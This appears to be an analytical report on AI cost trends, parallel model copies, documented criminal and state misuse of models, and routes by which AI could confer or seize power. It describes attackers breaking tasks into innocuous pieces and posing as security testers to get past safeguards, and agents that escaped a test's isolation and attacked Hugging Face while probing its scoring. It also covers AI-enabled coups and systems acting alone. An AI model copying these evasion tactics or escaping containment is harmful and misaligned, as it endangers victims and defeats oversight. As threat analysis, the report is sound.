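The estimates differ mainly because the researchers track different models. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score, and Gundlach and colleagues focus on models that offer the best performance for their price. Zhu estimates prices across all the benchmarked models on sale, including those that few careful buyers would choose. A buyer who switched to the cheapest adequate model every few weeks could cut costs at roughly Epoch AI's rate, at least on work that resembles the benchmarks, while one who kept the same model would have seen its price fall by only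 about 7 per cent a year.

Zhu's result for completed tasks is weak evidence against the other studies. Zhu took the number of tokens each model needs per task from a single set of measurements in mid-2026 and applied it to earlier months as well. The data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, and Zhu says the data cannot test Epoch AI's result. But developers can train models for popular benchmarks, so the price of a given benchmark score may have fallen faster than the price of useful work.

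Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending.

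Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these bills are rising because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as people on tasks at their 50% horizon, and that this share hasn't increased. For the $700 task, 3 per cent is $21. If that pays for one attempt, adding $50 for a human check brings the cost per success to ($21 + $50) / 0.5 = $142, about a fifth of the expert's cost.

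Exclusive access to a capability is valuable to anyone seeking power, but falling costs make it short-lived. The cost of a given score falls by about 66 per cent a quarter when models first reach it and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A rival who can't afford the best model today may be able to afford its equivalent within a year.

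### What copying adds to hiring

An operator who finds that a model does a job well can start another thousand copies almost at once, if the chips are available, and shut them down when the work is finished. Every copy has the same skills, so the operator can learn a lot about the others by testing one. A company can't copy a brilliant programmer this way, so it has to recruit people of varying skill, wait for them to leave their old jobs and teach them how the company works.

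Copies can also share notes, though notes convey facts much better than experience. For example, if one copy works out how a supplier's ordering system behaves, it can write instructions in a file that all the others read before their next order.

A small Sakana AI project in 2025 made 4,773 calls in four hours, or about 20 a minute. If each call took three minutes, about 60 were running at any moment. Anthropic's own figure, reported in September 2026, was about 30,000 agents running at once. If that many agents ran day and night, they would work about 5 million hours a week, as much as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more than an hour of a person's, or nothing if the agent is stuck.

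More copies and faster copies help with different things. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A million copies could advise a million customers at once, but finishing a single long argument sooner would require each copy to think faster.

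### What limits a large number of copies

Chips are the most obvious limit on the number of parallel copies, because each running copy needs processors and fast memory. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. No single organisation would have all of that memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and developers also need their chips for training and for customers. Someone who stole a model would have one copy and would still have to find the hardware to run more.

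Coordination gets harder as the number of copies grows. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 30,000 can form about 450 million, so most of them can't talk to most of the others. Hundreds of agents did act together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. People can also become the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review now limits how fast work moves at Anthropic.

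Identical skill also means identical blind spots. If a thousand copies vote on a question, their agreement is much less reassuring than that of a thousand independent experts. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two copies' errors. If r is 0.2, for example, either 1,000 or 30,000 copies are worth about five independent opinions. Human colleagues also share assumptions, but they have different backgrounds and usually make a wider range of mistakes. An operator can lower the correlation by mixing models from different companies, as Sakana AI did. Shared weaknesses also make a large group easier to attack, because a hidden instruction that takes control of one copy will probably work on the others that read it.

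Finally, some tasks have to be done in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest gain in speed that n copies can bring:

gain in speed = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the share of the work that can't be split between copies. If s is 10 per cent, ten copies finish the job about 5 times as fast as one, a hundred copies about 9 times as fast, and 30,000 copies just under 10 times as fast.

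A model that thinks faster shortens only the thinking in a plan, and much of the plan's time may be spent waiting. Anthropic's examples, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, are learning what a drug does over decades, reaching the date of an election and turning a stranger into an old friend. If a plan takes twelve months and nine of them are spent waiting for deliveries, replies and official decisions, even infinitely fast thinking would still leave those nine months.

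## Malicious use recorded in 2025

Criminals and spies keep using a model only if it helps them, so their continued use shows which of its skills bring money, access or influence outside tests. Use alone is weak evidence, because subscriptions are cheap and people try many things that fail. The evidence is stronger when offenders relied on a model for months, sold its output or took something valuable from a victim.

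Most of the record comes from the companies whose models the offenders used. The main accounts are Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). GTG-1002, in the table, is Anthropic's label for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state.

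| Actor | Targets | The model's work | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extortionist | At least 17 organisations in a month | Break-ins, sorting stolen data, writing ransom notes | Stolen records; demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| North Korean remote workers | Technology companies | Programming, English, interview answers | Jobs and salaries |
| A ransomware seller in the UK | Buyers on criminal forums | Nearly all the difficult programming | Packages on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
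| GTG-1002 | About 30 companies and government agencies | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | A handful of break-ins |
| A Chinese group | Vietnamese telecoms, government and farming systems | Advice and code at almost every stage for nine months | Several systems apparently compromised |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | Audiences in Africa and the UK | Articles, video scripts, some images | Small audiences |

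### Coding and break-ins

The extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find vulnerable networks, enter them and copy data. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The extortionist threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' computers. Anthropic thinks one person with such an agent can have the impact of a criminal team. Anthropic gives no figure for ransoms paid, so the case is better evidence that an agent can help a criminal break into networks than that it can help them make money.

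GTG-1002's operators delegated more of the work to AI. They chose a target, and their harness divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked like routine technical work. The operators also claimed to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic bases its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. People still approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person therefore supplied 1 to 14 per cent of the working time. Such percentages understate people's contribution, because choosing whom to attack takes minutes and everything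 else depends on it.

Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. A stolen password is easy to check by trying to log in, but deciding whether a stolen document is valuable takes more judgement.

The harness made up for some of the model's other weaknesses. It kept a record of each campaign, so Claude could resume work after an interruption and other people could take over. Most of the tools were standard security programs that anyone can obtain. With this support and with people approving the main decisions, the group entered real networks about seven months before any model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

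The group breached only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. If that means five, the success rate was about one in six. The group could accept that rate because it attacked many targets at once and each took little of its staff's time. But the sustained activity also got the group detected, and over the following ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified.

Anthropic concluded that the ransomware seller could not have built the difficult parts of his product without Claude. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and writing it used to require a good knowledge of encryption and operating systems. The seller offered three packages and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic doesn't report how many he sold, so it is unclear whether he made money.

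### Language and impersonation

North Korean operatives take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state. The scheme began before language models, but it used to depend on people with years of technical training, according to Anthropic's (2025) summary of its August report. Anthropic reports that the operatives it found could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs.

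About 61 per cent of their activity on Claude was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 per cent general programming and 10 per cent interview preparation. They also needed help with ordinary office conversation. In one prompt that Anthropic wrote to illustrate the case, the user asks what a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic means.

Anthropic may have overestimated how helpless these workers were, because people mostly ask for help with things they can't do, and Anthropic doesn't see the work they do without Claude. It also cites an FBI estimate that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the estimate covers the whole scheme and doesn't show how much Claude added. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also includes deceptive employment schemes, so the pattern was not limited to one company's model.

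Fraudsters used the same language skills for simpler tasks. The scam networks that OpenAI banned, which probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, used ChatGPT mostly to translate and write messages. One network invited people to an investment chat group whose other members were all fake. The scammers had translated the group's whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, including scheduling staff and assigning desks and dormitory places.

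Advertisements on criminal forums also suggest what offenders want, since sellers presumably advertise what customers will pay for. In 2025, sellers advertised almost every notable AI tool on these forums as able to help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other information), according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The advertisements don't prove that the tools work.

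### Data analysis

Attackers have to read stolen data before they can make much use of it, and in two cases Claude did this for them. It went through the files the extortionist had stolen, estimated how much each victim could pay and wrote a ransom note that mentioned the victim's finances and legal duties. For GTG-1002, it sorted database contents by their intelligence value, which would otherwise have taken analysts a long time.

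Governments wanted similar help with personal data. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that an Iranian state-backed group had tried to build a tool to answer plain-language questions about people, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked for a proposal for a system to track the travel of people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. The user didn't ask for help building the system, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built it.

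Errors in this work matter less to the people doing it than errors in many other jobs. If a model overlooks a valuable file, the thief still has the rest. A police force may not care if it wrongly marks someone as dangerous and detains them, though the mistake harms that person.

### Persuasion

Models were more useful for persuading one person at a time than for reaching a crowd. A Telegram chatbot marketed for romance scams had more than 10,000 monthly users. Its operators offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic thinks the chatbot helped scammers write convincing messages in languages they spoke badly. The number of users shows demand, but nobody has published how much money the scammers took.

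Stop News achieved much less. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them widely or that news outlets had cited them. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw no breakthrough in the influence operations that used Gemini, and it found none of their generated articles online.

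This is consistent with the trials in which models were more persuasive than champion debaters, because the researchers paid people to take part in those conversations, while Stop News had to find its own audience. A fraudster also has to find people who will engage, but needs only a few victims, each of whom may lose thousands of dollars.

### Whether offenders gained new abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much the models helped offenders. OpenAI found that offenders were fitting AI into their existing methods and had gained no novel offensive capability from its models. Anthropic wrote that AI was removing the need for years of training.

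OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly answering different questions. OpenAI compared what its models produced with what was already publicly available, while Anthropic compared what an offender achieved with what that person could apparently have done alone. Ransomware built from known methods is nothing new to security researchers, but making it was a new ability for a seller who couldn't program it himself. The extortionist and GTG-1002 also used a different kind of product, a programming agent that could act on networks, whereas the offenders in OpenAI's cases mostly asked for text and pieces of code.

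Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains, but its notes on Chinese, North Korean and Iranian groups repeatedly described their use of Gemini as a matter of productivity instead of new capabilities. It also listed five malicious programs with new AI features, two of them experimental. One of the programs in real use, which a Russian state-backed group deployed against Ukraine, relied on an open model to write commands for copying documents, though the programmers could have written such commands into the software beforehand.

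A North Korean group's failed attempt to use Claude in October 2024 gives a rough idea of what an offender could do without it. The group opened four accounts. Anthropic's systems banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others before sending Claude any requests. Outside researchers found that its campaign still went on to compromise more than 140 victims, though the group may have used another company's model.

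None of the cases in these reports involved a robot or a completed biological attack. The absence of robots fits their poor performance outside prepared settings, and robots are of little use for online theft. The absence of biological attacks is harder to interpret because such attacks were extremely rare before language models existed, so a year without one would be likely even if models had raised the risk considerably.

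### What company records miss

A company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI could tell that Stop News had written prompts for video generators, but couldn't confirm which generators it used. In another case, OpenAI learned from Anthropic's published account that an influence operation on Claude was linked to one OpenAI had banned the year before. Companies have no record of people who run open models on their own computers.

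The offenders whom companies catch are probably also less careful than average. An Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the campaign. A more disciplined group would have removed both. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of what the best-hidden users can do.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in how those cases make them look. A dramatic attack makes a model look powerful and supports the argument for stronger safeguards. OpenAI emphasised that its models refused openly malicious requests, and estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. These interests don't make the accounts false, but published cases are a poor guide to how common or how autonomous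 misuse is.

Even one company's descriptions of autonomy can shift. In August Anthropic wrote that Claude Code had made tactical and strategic decisions for the extortionist. In November, when comparing that case with GTG-1002, it described the humans in the earlier case as "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true, so a list of the decisions people made is more useful than the word "autonomous".

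Outside researchers asked for more proof of the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have helped other security teams look for traces. It said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The main claims are plausible, and some, including the false results, reflect badly on Anthropic's own product, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is based on logs that only Anthropic has analysed publicly.

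### What victims reported

Police data misses different cases, so it is a useful comparison. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the totals, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the figures for investment scams.

| | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
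|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 1 million | 22,364 | About 2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | About 4% |
| Losses from investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | About 7% |

AI-related losses were slightly lower than the $929 million that IC3 reported for romance scams of all kinds. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, made up 71 per cent of AI-related losses but only 41 per cent of losses overall, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubled what a scammer could take.

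The FBI said the AI figures might be too low. A victim can't easily tell whether a model translated a message, and translation was one of the most common uses in OpenAI's cases. But even if AI-related losses were five times as high as reported, nearly four fifths of all reported losses would not have involved AI. The count also covers more than language models, since the FBI's examples in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) include cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos. The count doesn't help measure espionage, because a ministry may never find out that its files were copied.

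### How misuse changed in 2026

Reports from early 2026 described much the same pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that offenders made further productivity gains in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described offenders who combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models for different parts of an operation.

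In a later report, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said it had found an attacker with a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes AI helped to develop the program. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this.

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now supplies much of the harness that GTG-1002 had to build. The cases cover December 2025 to August 2026:

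- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did.
- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents searched security products and network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock, and the work on appliances turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a single month.
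- A French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic warns that these cases are more notable than typical misuse. The cases also did not require its strongest models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it published, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

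Several attackers paid nothing for the computing power. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners were billed for the model's use and the traffic appeared to be theirs. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried unsuccessfully to access an unreleased Claude model.

The September report also covers surveillance, conventional weapons and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, as reported in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. A blocked attempt shows that someone wanted help, but not that they could have done the laboratory work.

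The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, according to METR's and OpenAI's reports of August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The case is evidence of what agents may do when a developer fails to contain them. It does not count as misuse here because no criminal directed the agents, so the usual response of banning criminals' accounts could not have prevented it.

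## Which routes to power the profile opened and which it blocked

The criminals and spies who used AI models in 2025 made up for the models' weaknesses themselves. Other routes to power need different skills, and sometimes nobody is available to supply a skill the model lacks. How much a missing skill matters depends on how the steps of a plan combine.

### When the weakest step decides the result

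Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. If we leave out machinery, the formula is

output per worker = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here B is the output when everyone works perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's step. Quantity can't replace quality in a chain like this, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Likewise, a thousand copies of a model that negotiates badly can't combine into one good negotiator. They can only make a thousand separate attempts, which helps if the plan needs a single success and failures do little harm.

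The formula also makes each step more valuable when the other steps go well. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to workers who hand some tasks to machines. The workers can spend more time on their remaining tasks, and their income can rise because those tasks are now the bottleneck for a more valuable product. In a plan to gain power, a person who supplies the one skill a model lacks could likewise demand more money, or a share of control, as the model gets better at everything else.

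The same reasoning applies to speed. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and a model is 100 times as fast at nine of them and a tenth as fast at the last.

| Who does the last step | Time for the whole plan | Arithmetic mean of the speeds | Harmonic mean of the speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, at 0.1 times human speed | 10 hours 5 minutes | 90 | 1.0 |
| A person | 1 hour 5 minutes | 90 | 9.2 |
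| A better model, at 100 times human speed | 6 minutes | 100 | 100 |

The harmonic mean gives the true gain in speed because the total time is the sum of the steps' times. Doubling the model's speed on its nine strong steps would save less than three minutes, while doubling it on the weak step would save five hours. The arithmetic mean would suit a case like ten separate businesses, where profits add up and one failure hardly matters.

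Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another. In the generalised mean that Fourati applied to GPT-5's scores, it equals 1 / (1 − p), so it is one half for the harmonic mean (p = −1) and infinite for the arithmetic mean (p = 1). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, finds that tasks machines can't do hold back the rest more when the elasticity is lower. The bottleneck eases if people move from the automated tasks to those that machines can't do.

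On One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a real case of a person filling such a gap. With suitable prompts and software, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical evidence) in two days. The traditional method would have taken about 12 years of work. The model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limits accounted for less than 1 per cent of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them.

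Passing a step to a person also takes time. If an agent needs two hours for a step that a person can do in one, but briefing the person takes another hour and a half, the operator saves half an hour by leaving the step to the agent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be cheapest to give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps around it. The paper's data fit this, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. An operator may therefore remove people from a plan while they are still better than the model at some of the steps.

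### Why harm can come before the benefits

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links will delay the large gains from AI, because people must automate nearly all of them first. For example, computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. An attacker, however, may need to break only one link. If a network has 100 possible entry points and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of holding, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them hold.

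Forecasts differ on how long the weak links will last. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) expects them to restrain a growth explosion. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), that paper suggests output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040. Even in the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13 per cent a year by then. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30 per cent, mostly because it expects automation to come earlier.

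These forecasts cover every kind of task in an economy. A route to power requires only some of those tasks, so slow economic growth would be weak evidence that all such routes were blocked.

### Six routes compared

| Route | Skills it needs | Main bottleneck in 2025 | Who could fill it | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion and fraud by people using models | Coding, hacking tools, languages, sorting data | False results, choice of targets | The offenders themselves | Largely eased |
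| Mass persuasion | Argument, languages, an audience | Reaching people and keeping them persuaded | Owners of large platforms and popular chatbots | Little sign of easing |
| Faster AI research | Coding, running experiments, choosing what to try | Open-ended work and research judgement | A laboratory's own researchers | Partly eased |
| A small group replacing its staff | Most office, police and military work | Reliability, memory, physical work | The staff the group wants to do without | Partly eased for computer work, much less for physical work |
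| Biological weapons | Knowledge, planning, laboratory technique, materials | Hands-on work | A trained biologist | Unclear |
| A system acting alone | Whatever its plan requires, plus memory and concealment | Long plans, memory, access to money and chips | People it hires or deceives | Partly eased |

Intrusion was the first route to open because it suits a model with uneven abilities unusually well. Attempts take few resources, many results are easy to check, and the steps that need a person take only minutes. GTG-1002 got into perhaps one in six of its targets. At that rate, if its roughly 30 attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 99.6 per cent. By September 2026, the offenders in some attacks did little more than choose the targets. Needing a person for that step is a weak safeguard because choosing targets is easy.

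In a biological attack, by contrast, attempts are slow and failures are hard to diagnose. Most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with models, though a trained biologist could supply the missing skill. Jones mentions that someone could also get around a weak link by using a model superhuman at software engineering to hack a virology laboratory. It is unclear how much the bottleneck has eased, because the trial is now more than a year old and what a person would have managed in the laboratory can't be inferred from companies' records of blocked requests.

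With mass persuasion, the weak step is outside the model. A campaign's average effect on opinion is roughly

average effect = share of people reached × lasting change per person

In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect after five to ten months was 1.9 points. A chatbot that reached 1 per cent of voters with that effect would move average opinion by 0.019 points. A television message that moved each viewer by 0.1 points but reached half the voters would move it by 0.05 points, more than twice as much.

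The company behind a popular chatbot has a much larger audience, and better arguments from newer models don't change who controls that audience. About 13 per cent of eligible British voters asked chatbots about election topics in the week before the 2024 election. If one company had run all those chatbots and persuaded every one of those voters as strongly as in the trials, average opinion would have moved by about a quarter of a point. That is an upper limit, since most of those people wanted information and could have checked the answers elsewhere.

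### AI research that speeds up AI research

If AI could speed up its own development, the other gaps might not last long. A laboratory can benefit from a model with serious weaknesses, because its researchers can do the work the model does badly. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, so a model that codes well could help even if its research ideas are poor. A model that is very good at scheduling experiments and optimising software could also help a laboratory do more research with the same chips.

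In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. Despite the increase, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

The two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, all the work together would have gone 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require half of the work to take no time. The calculation is rough, because Claude also helps people with the work it doesn't lead, and the work it leads may be easier or less important than the rest. The Next Web reports that Anthropic explains its bottleneck in human code review by Amdahl's law.

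*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. It focuses on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2's performance on one basic measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

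The model uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI ability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on AI ability. If a is 0.3, b is 1 and c is 0.5, then a + bc is 0.8, and growth slows down unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If models become more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.5, the sum is 1.05 and growth speeds up by itself. In traditional industries, a alone is well below 1 because discoveries get harder to find.

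In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition is met if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came out, which makes the loop roughly 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be, but they see signs that the gain is rising.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In a simple version of the model, a loop at 60 per cent of the required strength eventually makes algorithms improve 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would with no loop, if staff and chips keep growing at the same rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Anthropic's finding on pace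 therefore doesn't rule out a loop close to the threshold.

The estimate of 9 per cent is uncertain. It depends on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows also vary widely, from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole training process.

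Three bottlenecks could weaken the loop as models improve. AI companies might still need human researchers to judge what to try, which was a weakness of models even in late 2026. High-quality data could run short. The third bottleneck is chips, which researchers need for experiments to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If automated researchers have to wait for chips as human ones do, adding a million more would help little. An attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

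AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency. If both parts start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second part 100 times as efficient raises A to 0.99, and no further improvement to that part alone can raise it above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI is likeliest to help where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and less likely to help with the basic design of models.

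An acceleration could also be narrow, with models getting much better at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms while still progressing slowly in business or negotiation. A laboratory with such models would have a rapidly improving research tool, but the models' abilities would be even more uneven than in 2025.

Faster research wouldn't necessarily give one laboratory a lead either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, research can amplify itself across the whole group even if it doesn't within any single organisation. In that case they would all speed up together, and a decisive strategic advantage would be harder to get than if a single laboratory could sustain this process in secret.

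### Replacing the people who could refuse

Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting leaders replace those people with systems loyal only to them. The systems in this scenario are more capable than the models of 2025.

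If each participant has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 1,000 participants has almost no chance of staying secret, while one with ten has a 90 per cent chance. In practice, people's decisions to refuse are not independent, since they often wait to see what others do, but needing fewer people clearly helps the plotters. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic lists authoritarian surveillance among that scenario's risks.

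Copies of a model also lack the variety of a human staff. Officials can each decide whether to obey an order, but when many copies run the same model with the same instructions, one decision by its developers largely settles whether they all comply. This could protect a country if the model reliably refused illegitimate orders, or remove a protection if a small group had trained it to obey.

In 2025 this route was mostly closed. Agents were too unreliable and their memory was too poor to run an office for months, and robots couldn't have replaced a police force or even a cleaning crew. For most routes people can do what the model can't, but here those people are the ones the plotters are trying to avoid. Surveillance was an exception, because a few officials can use a model to sort records that many analysts would otherwise have to sort.

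By late 2026 agents could do more of the computer work, though at OpenAI they completed only 35 per cent of research tasks that take people four to eight hours. People were still needed to make arrests and hold buildings. Morris and colleagues suggest why the remaining protection could disappear quickly. They expect systems with very uneven abilities to work alongside people. They expect systems with more even abilities to have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than staff, at which point they could quickly replace staff wholesale. This hypothesis is about jobs in general, but it would also apply to ministries.

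A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the seizure of power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A coup by a small group could therefore make it much easier for the systems to take power for themselves.

### Whether one strength can supply the others

Bostrom's argument that one superpower may yield the others relies on a system being able to exchange what it is good at for what it lacks. The clearest present-day example is a company whose model earns revenue by coding, which pays for chips and data that improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say that such effects are self-evidently occurring within firms. But the company owns the money and decides how to spend it, so this loop gives power to the company rather than the model.

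A system acting alone would have to take resources or persuade someone to provide them. Hacking is the most direct way to get them. A system could in principle run on stolen access keys, as one activist's agents did in 2026. It would lose access once the owner noticed the bill and cancelled the keys.

Buying a missing skill is less direct. It works best for standard services, because a system that lacks a skill may not be able to judge the work it pays for.

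In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They argue that what a system can achieve depends partly on the access and authority people give it. The Russian persuasion operation Stop News supports their argument, since it had a capable model but almost no audience. Drug development does too, since Mollick notes that ten times as many promising ideas would still have to wait for clinical trials and regulators.

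Hacking can give an AI system access that nobody granted it. OpenAI's agents gained such access within days when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But they were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them. Such access becomes lasting power only if a system can also keep running somewhere its operator doesn't control.

Morris and colleagues argue that gaps in a system's abilities keep it dependent on people. The 2025 profile supports this argument, at least for long plans, but the argument is weaker for accidents. Morris and colleagues also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman narrow skills lacks the common sense to foresee the consequences of its actions. Such a system could cause serious damage without being able to carry out a plan of its own.

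They also warn about a rising floor, meaning improvement in a system's weakest abilities. Complex attacks need reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a higher floor could make existing strengths more dangerous even if those strengths didn't grow. Between 2025 and late 2026, models got much better at unfamiliar games, office software and long tasks, which had been among the weaknesses that kept them dependent on humans. The size of this effect is unknown, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks.

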